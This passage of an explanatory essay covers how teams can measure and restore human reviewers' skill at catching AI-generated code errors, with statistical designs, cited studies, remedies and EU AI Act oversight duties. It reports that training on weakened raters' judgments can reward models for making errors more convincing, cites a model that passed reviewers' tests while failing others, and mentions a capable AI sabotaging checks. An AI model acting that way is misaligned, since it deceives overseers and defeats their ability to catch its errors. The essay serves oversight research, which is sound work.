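The team also has to decide what counts as catching an error. The experts in the *EduPanel* study agreed less with planted errors than with correct outputs, but they revised their own ratings in only 21 percent of cases with a planted error, compared with 17 percent of cases without one. An engineer may likewise suspect that a change is wrong and approve it anyway. If the team wants to know which errors reviewers stop, it should count only the changes they would send back.

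### A reference panel and a comparison group

The team also needs a reference panel of reviewers with stable skill to measure how hard the new errors are, as Ben did in the earlier example. The panel reviews the same old and new changes as the engineers.

The panel is most useful when engineers have lost one particular skill. In the earlier example of timing bugs, the old errors hardly tested the skill the engineers had lost, so the new errors looked harder than they were. Panel members who can still find timing bugs would catch as many new errors as old ones, and the team would see that its engineers had changed. Passing a test on old errors doesn't prove that panel members can still find timing bugs, so the team should choose some members for that skill.

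The team could also use a stored AI model as a reference, because a model that is run unchanged can't lose skill. But errors that are hard for AI to spot may not be hard for people. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers mostly flagged different paragraphs. An AI reference can therefore supplement the human panel but not replace it.

To learn whether AI use caused any loss of skill, the team needs some engineers to use little or no AI, and it should choose them at random. Wang and Baiocchi propose four kinds of group: people who always have AI help, people who never do, people who start at different dates and people who stop at different dates. They define the "skilling effect" as the difference between how people perform once they lose AI help and how they would have performed without ever having it. A negative effect suggests deskilling.

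One study found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of AI assistance took account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. A trial by the software team would measure the effect of using a series of releases, not a single tool, because the team changes models during the study. The groups would still be comparable as long as they reviewed the same stored changes on the same dates.

Gan and Gan suggest introducing the tool to whole teams in random order, since colleagues pick up each other's habits. At any given time, some teams would have used the tool for longer than others. Employers may accept this more easily than a permanent ban on AI for some staff, but eventually every team will have the tool.

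Without a comparison group, a study could easily blame AI agents for changes in code review that may have other causes. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after the projects started using AI agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. The study wasn't randomised, and the comparison developers may have used AI in ways that the records didn't show.

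### The statistical model

For each wrong change, the model predicts the chance p that a given engineer catches it at a given date:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + s + k·u − r − e

The left side is on the same log-odds scale as the Rasch model. On the right, a is the engineer's ability at the first date, and s is the change in skill since then that all engineers share. Because u is 1 for engineers who use AI and 0 for those who don't, k is the extra change since the first date among AI users. The term r is how much harder the release's errors are, on average, than the first release's, and e is how much harder this error is than the average for its release.

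Trattner proposes a similar model, with separate effects for people and for claims. Each engineer judges many errors and several engineers judge each error, so the judgments aren't independent. A model that ignores this will make the results look more certain than they are.

In the earlier worked example, engineers caught 70 percent of the old errors in the first year. Two years later, they caught 62 percent of the old errors and 50 percent of the new ones. If all of them used AI, the drop on old errors gives s + k = −0.35, and the gap between old and new errors at the second date gives r = 0.50. Working out how much of the −0.35 is k requires results from engineers without AI.

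The model needs a second equation for false alarms. Here p is the chance that an engineer flags a change, whether it is right or wrong:

z(p) = −threshold + w × d′

The number w is ½ for wrong changes and −½ for correct ones, and d′ is the engineer's sensitivity. The team lets the threshold and d′ each vary by engineer, date and release. If engineers have only become less willing to send code back, the threshold will change with date but d′ will not.

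Both equations assume that a loss of skill lowers detection equally for every release's errors. The grid of AI detectors showed that this kind of assumption can fail. With two releases, the team can't check it, because it has three detection rates and three unknowns (starting ability, change in skill and change in difficulty), so the model always fits perfectly. A third release gives it six detection rates and only five unknowns. The results might look like this:

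| | First release's errors | Second release's errors | Third release's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date 1 | 70% | – | – |
| Date 2 | 62% | 50% | – |
| Date 3 | 59% | 46% | 39% |

Between the second and third dates, detection fell by about 0.15 on the log-odds scale for both the first and the second release's errors, which fits the model. If detection of the second release's errors had fallen to 40 percent, the engineers would have been losing skill faster on the newer kind of error, and a single number for lost skill would have been misleading.

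### How many judgments the study needs

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 62 percent on the old errors, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the team needs about 550 judgments of wrong changes at each date:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.62 × 0.38) / (0.70 − 0.62)² ≈ 550

Detecting a fall from 70 to 50 percent would take only about 90 observations at each date. A small team could therefore find out whether its engineers have lost enough skill to explain the whole fall, but not whether they have lost enough to explain only part of it.

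The formula treats every judgment as independent, but engineers' skills will change by different amounts. Suppose the true changes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between engineers. If 20 engineers each judge 28 old errors at both dates, the team has 560 judgments per date but only about a 60 percent chance of detecting the fall. To get back to 80 percent, the team could have each engineer judge about 70 old errors, or keep 28 errors each and increase the number of engineers to 32. Adding engineers is better because it takes about 900 judgments per date instead of about 1,400.

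Trattner notes that more judgments can't fully make up for too few different errors, because the result may then depend on a few odd ones. Trattner recommends simulating the whole study in advance, including differences between people and items, to find out how large it has to be.

Adding a comparison group means the study needs more judgments. If AI users fall from 70 to 62 percent and the others stay at 70, the team needs about 1,060 independent judgments from each group at each date to detect the difference, roughly four times as many in total as for the simple before-and-after test. People will also leave during a study that lasts years. In Trattner's example, researchers who expect 80 percent of people to stay should recruit 25 percent more than they need.

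A test also needs many correct cases to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 wrong and 100 correct cases measure sensitivity with a standard error of about 0.25 when reviewers catch half the errors and raise false alarms on 5 percent of correct work. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35, so they could easily miss a fall in sensitivity from 1.8 to 1.3. Using 400 correct cases with the same 100 wrong ones reduces the standard error of each test to 0.16.

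At 15 minutes per change, the 112 reviews in the second round would take each engineer 28 hours. The review time grows with every release, so the team might eventually test only the errors from the first release and the latest two. Most teams would probably have to pool their results with other teams or accept that they can detect only large changes.

### Reading the results

Suppose engineers caught 70 percent of errors and flagged 10 percent of correct changes at the first date. The table shows some possible results at the second date.

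| Old errors caught | New errors caught | False alarms | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | Engineers have lost skill or are making less effort; new errors are no harder |
| 70% | 50% | 10% | New errors are harder to spot |
| 62% | 50% | 10% | Some of each |
| 50% | 50% | 3.5% | Engineers have raised their flagging threshold |
| 78% | 50% | 10% | Engineers have become better at the old errors and the new ones are much harder, or engineers recognise the old errors |

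If the test had included only the old errors, the first and fourth rows would differ only in false alarms. If the comparison group of engineers who don't use AI also falls from 70 to 50 percent on the old errors, AI use is probably not the cause, and the team should look for something that affected everyone, such as a new code review tool. Running the earlier test with a bonus and a minimum reading time at both dates would help separate lost skill from lost effort.

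False alarms should be counted separately for each model. If engineers now flag 10 percent of the old model's correct changes but 25 percent of the new model's, the new code's unfamiliar style may be confusing them.

If the detection rate for the old errors goes from 70 to 67 percent and the difference isn't significant, the engineers may still have lost some skill. Trattner recommends that researchers decide in advance what size of change would be too small to matter, then test whether the result is within that range. If detection hasn't changed, the team would need about 1,440 independent judgments at each date to have an 80 percent chance of showing that any change is less than 5 points in either direction.

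### What can go wrong with a frozen set

Engineers may remember old errors or hear about them. Rotating the sets stops an engineer from seeing a change twice in the test, but she may have reviewed it in live work, read about the bug after it caused a failure, or talked to a colleague who saw it in the test. To check for this, the team can hold back some old errors and introduce a few at each test date. If engineers catch a larger share of the errors their colleagues have already seen than of the newly introduced ones, the old set has leaked.

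Old errors may also look dated. An engineer who recognizes an outdated naming style may guess that the change comes from the old model and look harder for its typical bugs, or may reject anything unfamiliar. More false alarms on the old model's correct changes would suggest that engineers are rejecting unfamiliar code. The team should also drop errors that depend on software no longer in use, as NAEP did with outdated science questions.

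Engineers may have learned to catch new kinds of error and forgotten how to catch old ones. If they catch 62 percent of the old errors, down from 70, and 72 percent of the new ones, they have lost a skill they may no longer need, and the team would be wrong to call this a general decline. The team can reduce the problem by measuring each change on recent errors, using the first release's errors to compare the first and second dates, the second release's to compare the second and third, and so on. But the uncertainty accumulates with each step. With 550 judgments per cell, the margin of error on a change in skill is about 0.25 on the log-odds scale after one step and about 0.5 after four, which is more than the 0.35 loss in the example.

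The labels may miss the hardest errors. If nobody has found a bug, the team labels the change correct, and an engineer who spots the bug is recorded as raising a false alarm. The problem is worse if the team's checking improves over time. Suppose it labelled the first release with ordinary tests and found 100 errors, of which engineers caught 70. A better tool might have found 20 more, of which they caught only 4, lowering their detection rate from 70 to 62 percent. If the team uses the better tool only on the second release, the newer errors will seem harder even if they aren't. It therefore has to relabel the old changes whenever its tools improve, and it should use both people and AI because they tend to notice different things.

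A library of errors that reviewers have already caught is too easy. In the earlier table of obvious, middling and subtle errors, reviewers caught 70 of the old model's 100 errors, and few of those 70 were subtle. If the team stores the 70 and shows them to equally skilled engineers, the engineers will catch about 81 percent. The team might compare this with the 70 percent in its live records and conclude that its engineers have improved, or overlook a real loss of skill.

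A library made from the 30 errors that reviewers missed has the opposite fault. A team might build one by collecting errors from reports of live failures. Equally skilled engineers would catch only about 45 percent of the errors in it. The team can avoid both mistakes by storing a random sample of all known errors and using the results of a first test on that sample as its baseline.

### Finding engineers who will work without AI

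The comparison group may be the hardest part of the study to arrange. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it studied whether AI makes software developers faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes an experiment that METR began in August 2025. It covered 57 experienced developers and more than 800 tasks they chose from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI.

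More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour since its first study, which probably made the problem worse.

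Measured task times were 18 percent shorter with AI for ten developers from the first study and 4 percent shorter for the new recruits, though both intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and likely to understate the true speed-up, because the missing developers and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most.

The software team's study would have a similar bias. The engineers least willing to give up AI probably rely on it most and may have lost the most skill. If they drop out, the study will probably understate deskilling. The team should therefore test everyone it assigned, including engineers who went back to using AI, and compare the groups as originally assigned. An engineer who won't work without AI for a year may still agree to a few days of tests without it.

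METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does a fixed task. Both would help with recruitment, but a short experiment can't show a skill fading over years. METR also considers assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which is closer to what the software team needs, but expects even more developers to refuse.

Asking people to use an older model might be easier than asking them to use none. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The pilot measured speed, but a longer version could test participants on frozen errors before and after, to show whether newer models reduce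 skill faster than older ones. If both reduced it at the same rate, the groups would look alike and the study would miss the loss.

The team could also let everyone use AI and randomly choose some engineers to work without it one day a week. That would test whether regular practice preserves skill, but it wouldn't show how much skill people lose with no practice.

### If nobody stored the old errors

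Most teams probably have no frozen set from two years ago, but a software team can usually build a substitute from its version history, because later bug fixes show which old changes were wrong. The team can take a random sample of those changes, leave out any that its current engineers wrote, reviewed or fixed, and show the rest to reviewers alongside the new model's errors.

Comparing how well the same engineers catch old and new models' errors in one session requires no past test data. If they catch 62 percent of the old errors and 50 percent of the new ones, with similar false alarm rates for both models, the new errors are harder for them now, by about 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Part of this gap may exist because the engineers have lost a skill needed to catch the new errors, so the reference panel should review both sets too.

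This method measures lost skill less well. The team could compare today's 62 percent with the 70 percent in its records from two years ago, but the older figure comes from ordinary reviews, in which errors were rarer and engineers didn't know anyone was testing them. It could also compare engineers who rely heavily on AI with those who rarely use it, but the two groups may have differed in skill before AI arrived. Old test scores or records of each engineer's past reviews would help check this.

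If the version history is no use, the team may be able to run an old model again and collect new errors from it, provided the developer still offers the model or released it publicly for download. If the team uses similar tasks, these errors should be of the same kind as the ones engineers saw two years ago, though not the same errors.

Asking engineers whether they feel less skilled is a poor substitute for testing them. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that people's skills eroded over three survey waves, based largely on their stated confidence in solving problems and checking answers. People may lose confidence because they have lost skill, but they may also lose it because they have learned how easy it is to miss an AI's mistakes, which would make them better reviewers.

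A team with no usable history can store its current model's errors now and test its engineers on them. This will give it a baseline when the next model arrives, though it won't explain why detection has fallen over the past two years.

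## What each explanation implies for human oversight of AI

Once the software team has some idea why its engineers catch fewer errors, it has to choose a remedy. The evidence for the remedies is weaker than that for the causes, and much of it comes from short experiments or from people doing other kinds of work.

### If reviewers have lost skill

Engineers who have lost skill need practice without AI. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, compares people who work with AI to pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot, and argues that employers should require similar practice. The comparison is sensible, but the piece cites no trial and doesn't establish what people should practise. An engineer who writes code by hand every Friday may or may not stay good at reviewing it. Reviewing stored errors without AI and then seeing the answers would be closer to her job.

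There is indirect evidence that practice of this kind works. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people hired online checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. In the first round, people working without AI were right 75.1 percent of the time. In a later round, after the same pool of raters had more practice, they were right 82.7 percent of the time. Practice probably explains much of the gain, although some weaker raters may have left the pool between rounds. These raters were also learning a new task, and the study did not measure whether practice restores a lost skill.

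Periodic re-testing finds lost skill but does little to restore it unless the results lead to action. At European airports, for example, screeners with low hit rates must have more training. A test meant to teach also needs its own set of errors, because once engineers have seen the answers, the team can't use those errors to measure their skill again.

Another proposal is for the AI to ask questions or supply evidence and leave the verdict to the reviewer. Jain's team tested several versions of an assistant on the 280 sentences where its AI had the lowest confidence. When the assistant gave its verdict and reasoning, people were right about 86 percent of the time where the AI was right, compared with 71 percent without help, but they did worse than unaided people where the AI was wrong. When it gave only search results and quotations, people were right 79 percent of the time where the AI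 was right and 64 percent of the time where it was wrong, about the same as the 62 percent for unaided people.

This shows that an assistant can help without misleading people, but not that it preserves their skill, because Jain's team measured accuracy while people had the assistant. Rani's month of chatbot conversations had no comparison group. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who learned well by asking only about concepts had chosen to work that way. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) suggest asking for a person's judgment before showing her the AI's advice, but they haven't tested this. The idea that an AI keeps reviewers skilled by asking them questions is therefore plausible but mostly untested.

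### If the errors have become harder

Practice restores lost skill, but if the errors have become harder to spot, the engineers may not have lost any. They could still improve beyond their old level. The gain among Jain's raters was about 0.46 on the log-odds scale, and the same gain would take the software team's engineers from catching 50 percent of the new errors to catching 61 percent, about halfway back to 70. But Jain's raters were new to the task and had more to learn than experienced engineers, and no training helps with a bug that nobody could find by reading the code.

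As ChatGPT's mistakes became more subtle, OpenAI trained an AI to look for them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer and writes comments on what is wrong. To get known errors, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to record the bugs they inserted. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it and took a median of about 50 minutes per item.

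CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Training on the same kind of bugs gave it an advantage, but ordinary ChatGPT also beat the contractors without that training. McAleese's team says the contractors caught fewer because they wrote short reviews, some didn't know the particular software libraries, and some bugs were very hard to spot.

Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than the critic's. They deleted some of the critic's false claims, so the combined reviews included fewer invented bugs than the critic's, though more than those of people working alone. In signal detection terms, the AI raised the detection rate and the people lowered the AI's false alarm rate.

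These results are dated, since the models are more than two years old and the code samples were short. Raters preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63 percent of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made itself, but human raters had already caught those errors, so they were easier than average to spot.

More recent work shows that help from AI can make people miss errors they would otherwise have caught. Shi's team collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether an AI had lied. Three people judged each question, and the team counted their most common answer. Some people saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, people were right 36.7 percent of the time without help and 20.6 percent with the list. Accuracy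 fell by a similar amount, from 36.2 to 21.8 percent, when Gemini helped by splitting each question into smaller ones.

People's overall accuracy barely changed, because they did better on the questions the model got right. A team that tracked only overall accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't prove the help caused the fall, and their assistants couldn't search the web. Still, the list often contained the right answer. In one set of questions about lying, when the model's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11 percent of the people who chose from the list picked the right one, which is worse than choosing at random.

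A critic's comment points to a place in the code, so the engineer can check whether the bug is there. With a list of plausible answers, a reviewer has reasons to accept each one and no quick way to check them. This difference may explain why the critic helped and the list didn't, but the two studies also differ in their tasks, models and raters.

Persuasive writing doesn't affect checks that a machine can run. A test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. A formal proof is written in a language strict enough for a small program to verify every step. People still have to decide what to test or prove. Wen's trained model wrote programs that passed every test the reviewers thought of but failed others, and a valid formal proof can prove the wrong statement.

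Adding such checks can also make reviewers' detection rate look worse. In the earlier example, the newer model made 8 obvious, 12 middling and 20 subtle errors, and reviewers caught half of the 40. If automatic tests remove all the obvious errors and half of the middling ones, reviewers see 26 errors and catch about 8. Their detection rate falls from 50 to 32 percent, even though fewer errors get through (about 18 instead of 20).

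Longer review times should help if reviewers didn't have time to read the material, as in Wen's reading experiment. In other cases, the evidence is discouraging. McAleese's contractors missed many bugs in 50 minutes, and Shi's team found that even large increases in time spent did not reliably improve accuracy.

A developer can also change what it rewards, so that quick approval counts for less. Rewarding true correctness misled reviewers much less in Wen's experiment, though it made the solutions of Kirchner's mathematics model unreadable. McAleese's team had raters compare reviews of code containing a planted bug that the raters knew about, so they could see which review had found it. These raters agreed with one another more than raters who weren't told about a bug, and critic models trained without planted bugs did much worse. The method only works if someone knows where the error is,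 so it suits training a critic better than rating ordinary answers.

### If errors have become rare or reviewers too trusting

If engineers have raised their flagging threshold because errors are rare, the team can plant errors to make them more common. Suppose 4 percent of changes contain an error. Planting about 67 errors for every 1,000 real changes would bring the rate back to the first year's 10 percent. If the engineers respond as the signal detection formula predicts, they will again catch 70 percent of errors instead of 50, including 8 more of the 40 real ones. They will also send back 10 percent of good changes instead of 3.5 percent, or about 62 more.

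So to catch each extra bug, the team sends back about eight good changes and reviews eight planted ones. That is worthwhile for software that controls a medical device but probably not for an internal web page. A higher threshold may be the right response to a better model, in which case the falling detection rate needs no remedy.

Giving reviewers feedback on examples that include more errors might achieve the same with fewer resources. A similar approach led participants in Epping's study to miss fewer cancerous cells. The team could give its engineers a short daily set of stored changes, half of them wrong, with immediate feedback on their answers. It is uncertain whether the effect would carry over to live work later in the day, because Epping's study mixed the feedback images in with the others.

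Planted errors can also show that engineers notice errors without acting on them, as the experts in the *EduPanel* study often did. Training engineers to spot errors would not fix that problem. The team should ask why engineers approve changes they doubt, and may find that sending a change back takes too long or annoys a colleague.

Hiding whether work came from an AI is a natural remedy for too much trust, because teachers in Goulas's study corrected an unfairly low score less when they believed an AI had given it. This is easy in a test but harder at work, where engineers will assume that any change came from AI if AI writes most of the code. The team can still remove the model's name so that a new release's reputation doesn't influence them.

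### How the causes feed one another

When reviewers' judgments are used to train the next model, a loss of reviewer skill can make that model's errors harder to spot. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and raters approve 80 percent of the correct answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Raising the model's accuracy by one percentage point would add 0.5 points to its overall approval rate, and so would a one-point rise in the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Training on these judgments can therefore reward a model for making its errors more convincing as well as for making fewer of them.

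Suppose the raters lose skill and now approve 75 percent of correct answers and 45 percent of wrong ones. A one-point gain in accuracy then raises the approval rate by only 0.3 points, while a one-point rise in the miss rate, the share of wrong answers approved, still raises it by 0.5. Training therefore pushes harder towards convincing errors. If this raises the miss rate to 60 percent, a point of accuracy adds only 0.15 points, and the next round of training pushes harder still.

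Mistakes do the most damage when raters share them. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many judgments, so the reward model still learns roughly the right thing, but if most raters miss the same kind of error, it learns to reward that error. Help from AI can lead raters to share mistakes, since the people in Shi's study made more of the same mistakes as the model when they had help. McAleese's team likewise warns that AI critics may remove some human biases from the training data and add new, consistent ones.

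Some of these shared mistakes were already in ChatGPT's training data. McAleese's team ran its critic on answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person agreed 24 percent of the time that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second raters checked answers rated flawless without the critic, they rated only 6 percent that badly. The gap exaggerates the critic's effect on people, because the 24 percent covers only answers that the critic had picked out. But it shows that raters had approved errors that others could recognise once the critic pointed them out.

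The loop is weaker for the software team because its engineers help train the model only if the developer learns from which changes users accept, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up clicks. But the team has a smaller loop of its own, in which engineers trust a better model more, check its work less, and so get less practice at finding errors.

### Acting on the wrong explanation

The table shows what two remedies would do for the software team under each explanation. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate. The rates are based on the assumptions that practice restores exactly what engineers had lost and that the team plants enough errors to bring the detection rate back to 70 percent.

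| | Engineers lost skill | Errors became harder | Engineers raised their threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 50%, 10% | 50%, 10% | 50%, 3.5% |
| Practice without AI | 70%, 10% | 50%, 10% | 50%, 3.5% |
| Planted errors | 70%, 22% | 70%, 22% | 70%, 10% |

Practice helps in only one of the three cases, and in the other two the team wastes the hours it spends on it. Planted errors seem to work in all three, so a team that watches only its detection rate could be badly misled. If engineers have lost skill or the errors have become harder to spot, they reach 70 percent detection only by growing more suspicious of every change, and they get no better at telling good code from bad. For every 900 good changes, they send back about 110 more than before to catch 20 more errors.

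An AI assistant is a riskier remedy to misapply, because it takes practice away from engineers whose skill may already be fading. It can also harm the accuracy of reviewers who didn't need one. In Jain's later round, after raters had improved at the task, the evidence no longer helped them, and an assistant that showed its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than people with no help.

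A team that doesn't yet know the cause should start with measures that help regardless of the cause and are easy to undo. Automatic tests catch some errors either way, and recording false alarms takes little effort. The team should wait to introduce an assistant that gives verdicts, because it may change the engineers' skill before anyone has measured it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some organisations will have to show that their human oversight works. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers high-risk systems, such as those that help to choose job candidates. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the companies that supply these systems, called providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override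 or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the law describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. The standards matter because a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable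 now* (2026) explains.

Automation bias is close to what this section has called too much trust. Article 14 doesn't mention lost skill, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes a European Parliament opinion, written while the law was in preparation, that warned of people missing chances to refine their skills. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This leaves the deployer largely responsible for skill and workload, and the provider for the system's design. No amount of training will let a reviewer keep up if a new release makes errors that she has no means of seeing, so the provider and deployer would have to share their results to know which of them should act.

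Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't comply merely by warning people about automation bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also explain why a failure would be hard to prove. A reviewer who approves one wrong output may have trusted the AI too much or made an ordinary mistake, so a court would need to examine many decisions. It would also have to know the right answers, and experts and judges may disagree about some of them, such as whether a hiring process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert witnesses, who could look at records such as how quickly people approved outputs.

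The number of overrides alone is weak evidence of how well reviewers oversee a system. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 40 of them wrong, and reviewers override 20. They may have caught half of the errors, or rejected 20 good recommendations and caught none. To support a claim that its oversight is effective, an organisation would need to have a sample of the current system's outputs independently checked. It could then report how many of the wrong outputs reviewers stopped and how many of the correct ones they rejected. It should repeat this after every major update, because results from an older model may no longer hold.

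The false alarm rate also matters because reviewers can become too suspicious of the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 may give providers an incentive to encourage this, since it mentions only over-reliance. Too much suspicion can harm people, for example when a reviewer wrongly rejects an applicant whom the AI recommended accepting.

To show specifically that automation bias is under control, the organisation could have reviewers judge a random share of cases before seeing the AI's output. If they catch clearly fewer errors when they see the output first, they are relying on it too much. This would be difficult where the AI writes the whole output, as in code review, because the engineer has nothing to judge until the AI has finished. Ordinary code review probably falls outside Article 14 anyway, but the software team could use the same evidence to check whether its review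 works.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person catches half of the false matches and their misses are independent, together they catch 75 percent. If the same faces fool both of them, they still catch only half, so the organisation would have to test the pair together as well as each person separately.

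### If AI checkers become reliable

One could object that none of this will matter for long, because if an AI checker catches almost every error, the team can let its engineers' skill fade, as most people have let their mental arithmetic fade. Good evidence supports this. CriticGPT beat paid reviewers in 2024, and the AI rater that Jain's team built was right 87.7 percent of the time, against 80.6 percent for a majority vote of people. Where tests or formal proofs can settle whether an output is correct, a person reading it may soon add very little.

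Elsewhere, people are still useful if they catch errors that a checker misses. Suppose a checker catches 90 of 100 errors and engineers catch half of all errors. If the two are independent, engineers catch 5 of the remaining 10 and halve the number that get through. In Shi's study, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions, and people's mistakes overlapped less with a model's than two models' mistakes did with each other. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey taken after the AI conference AAAI-26 tried out AI reviews of research papers. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, but 49.4 percent agreed that the AI had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught.

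This advantage is harder to use than to find. Jain's team sent people only the sentences its AI was unsure about, gave them evidence without a verdict, and raised accuracy from 87.7 to 91.3 percent. Shi's team tried 260 combinations of tasks and ways of deciding when to trust the person, and on average even the best rule for each did slightly worse than using whichever was better, the person or the AI. An AI's confidence is a poor guide to the errors it makes confidently, which are the ones a person is most needed to catch.

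Someone also has to find out whether the checker is reliable, since its own verdicts can't show that. A new model may make errors that both the checker and the engineers miss, and the team will then record those outputs as correct. Jain and colleagues add that a more capable AI might deliberately sabotage the checking, and that people would still have to judge whether AI systems follow human values. So even a team with a good checker would need some people to examine a sample of the outputs the checker approved. They would see few errors, most of them subtle, and would get little of the ordinary reviewing practice that once taught them to recognize errors.
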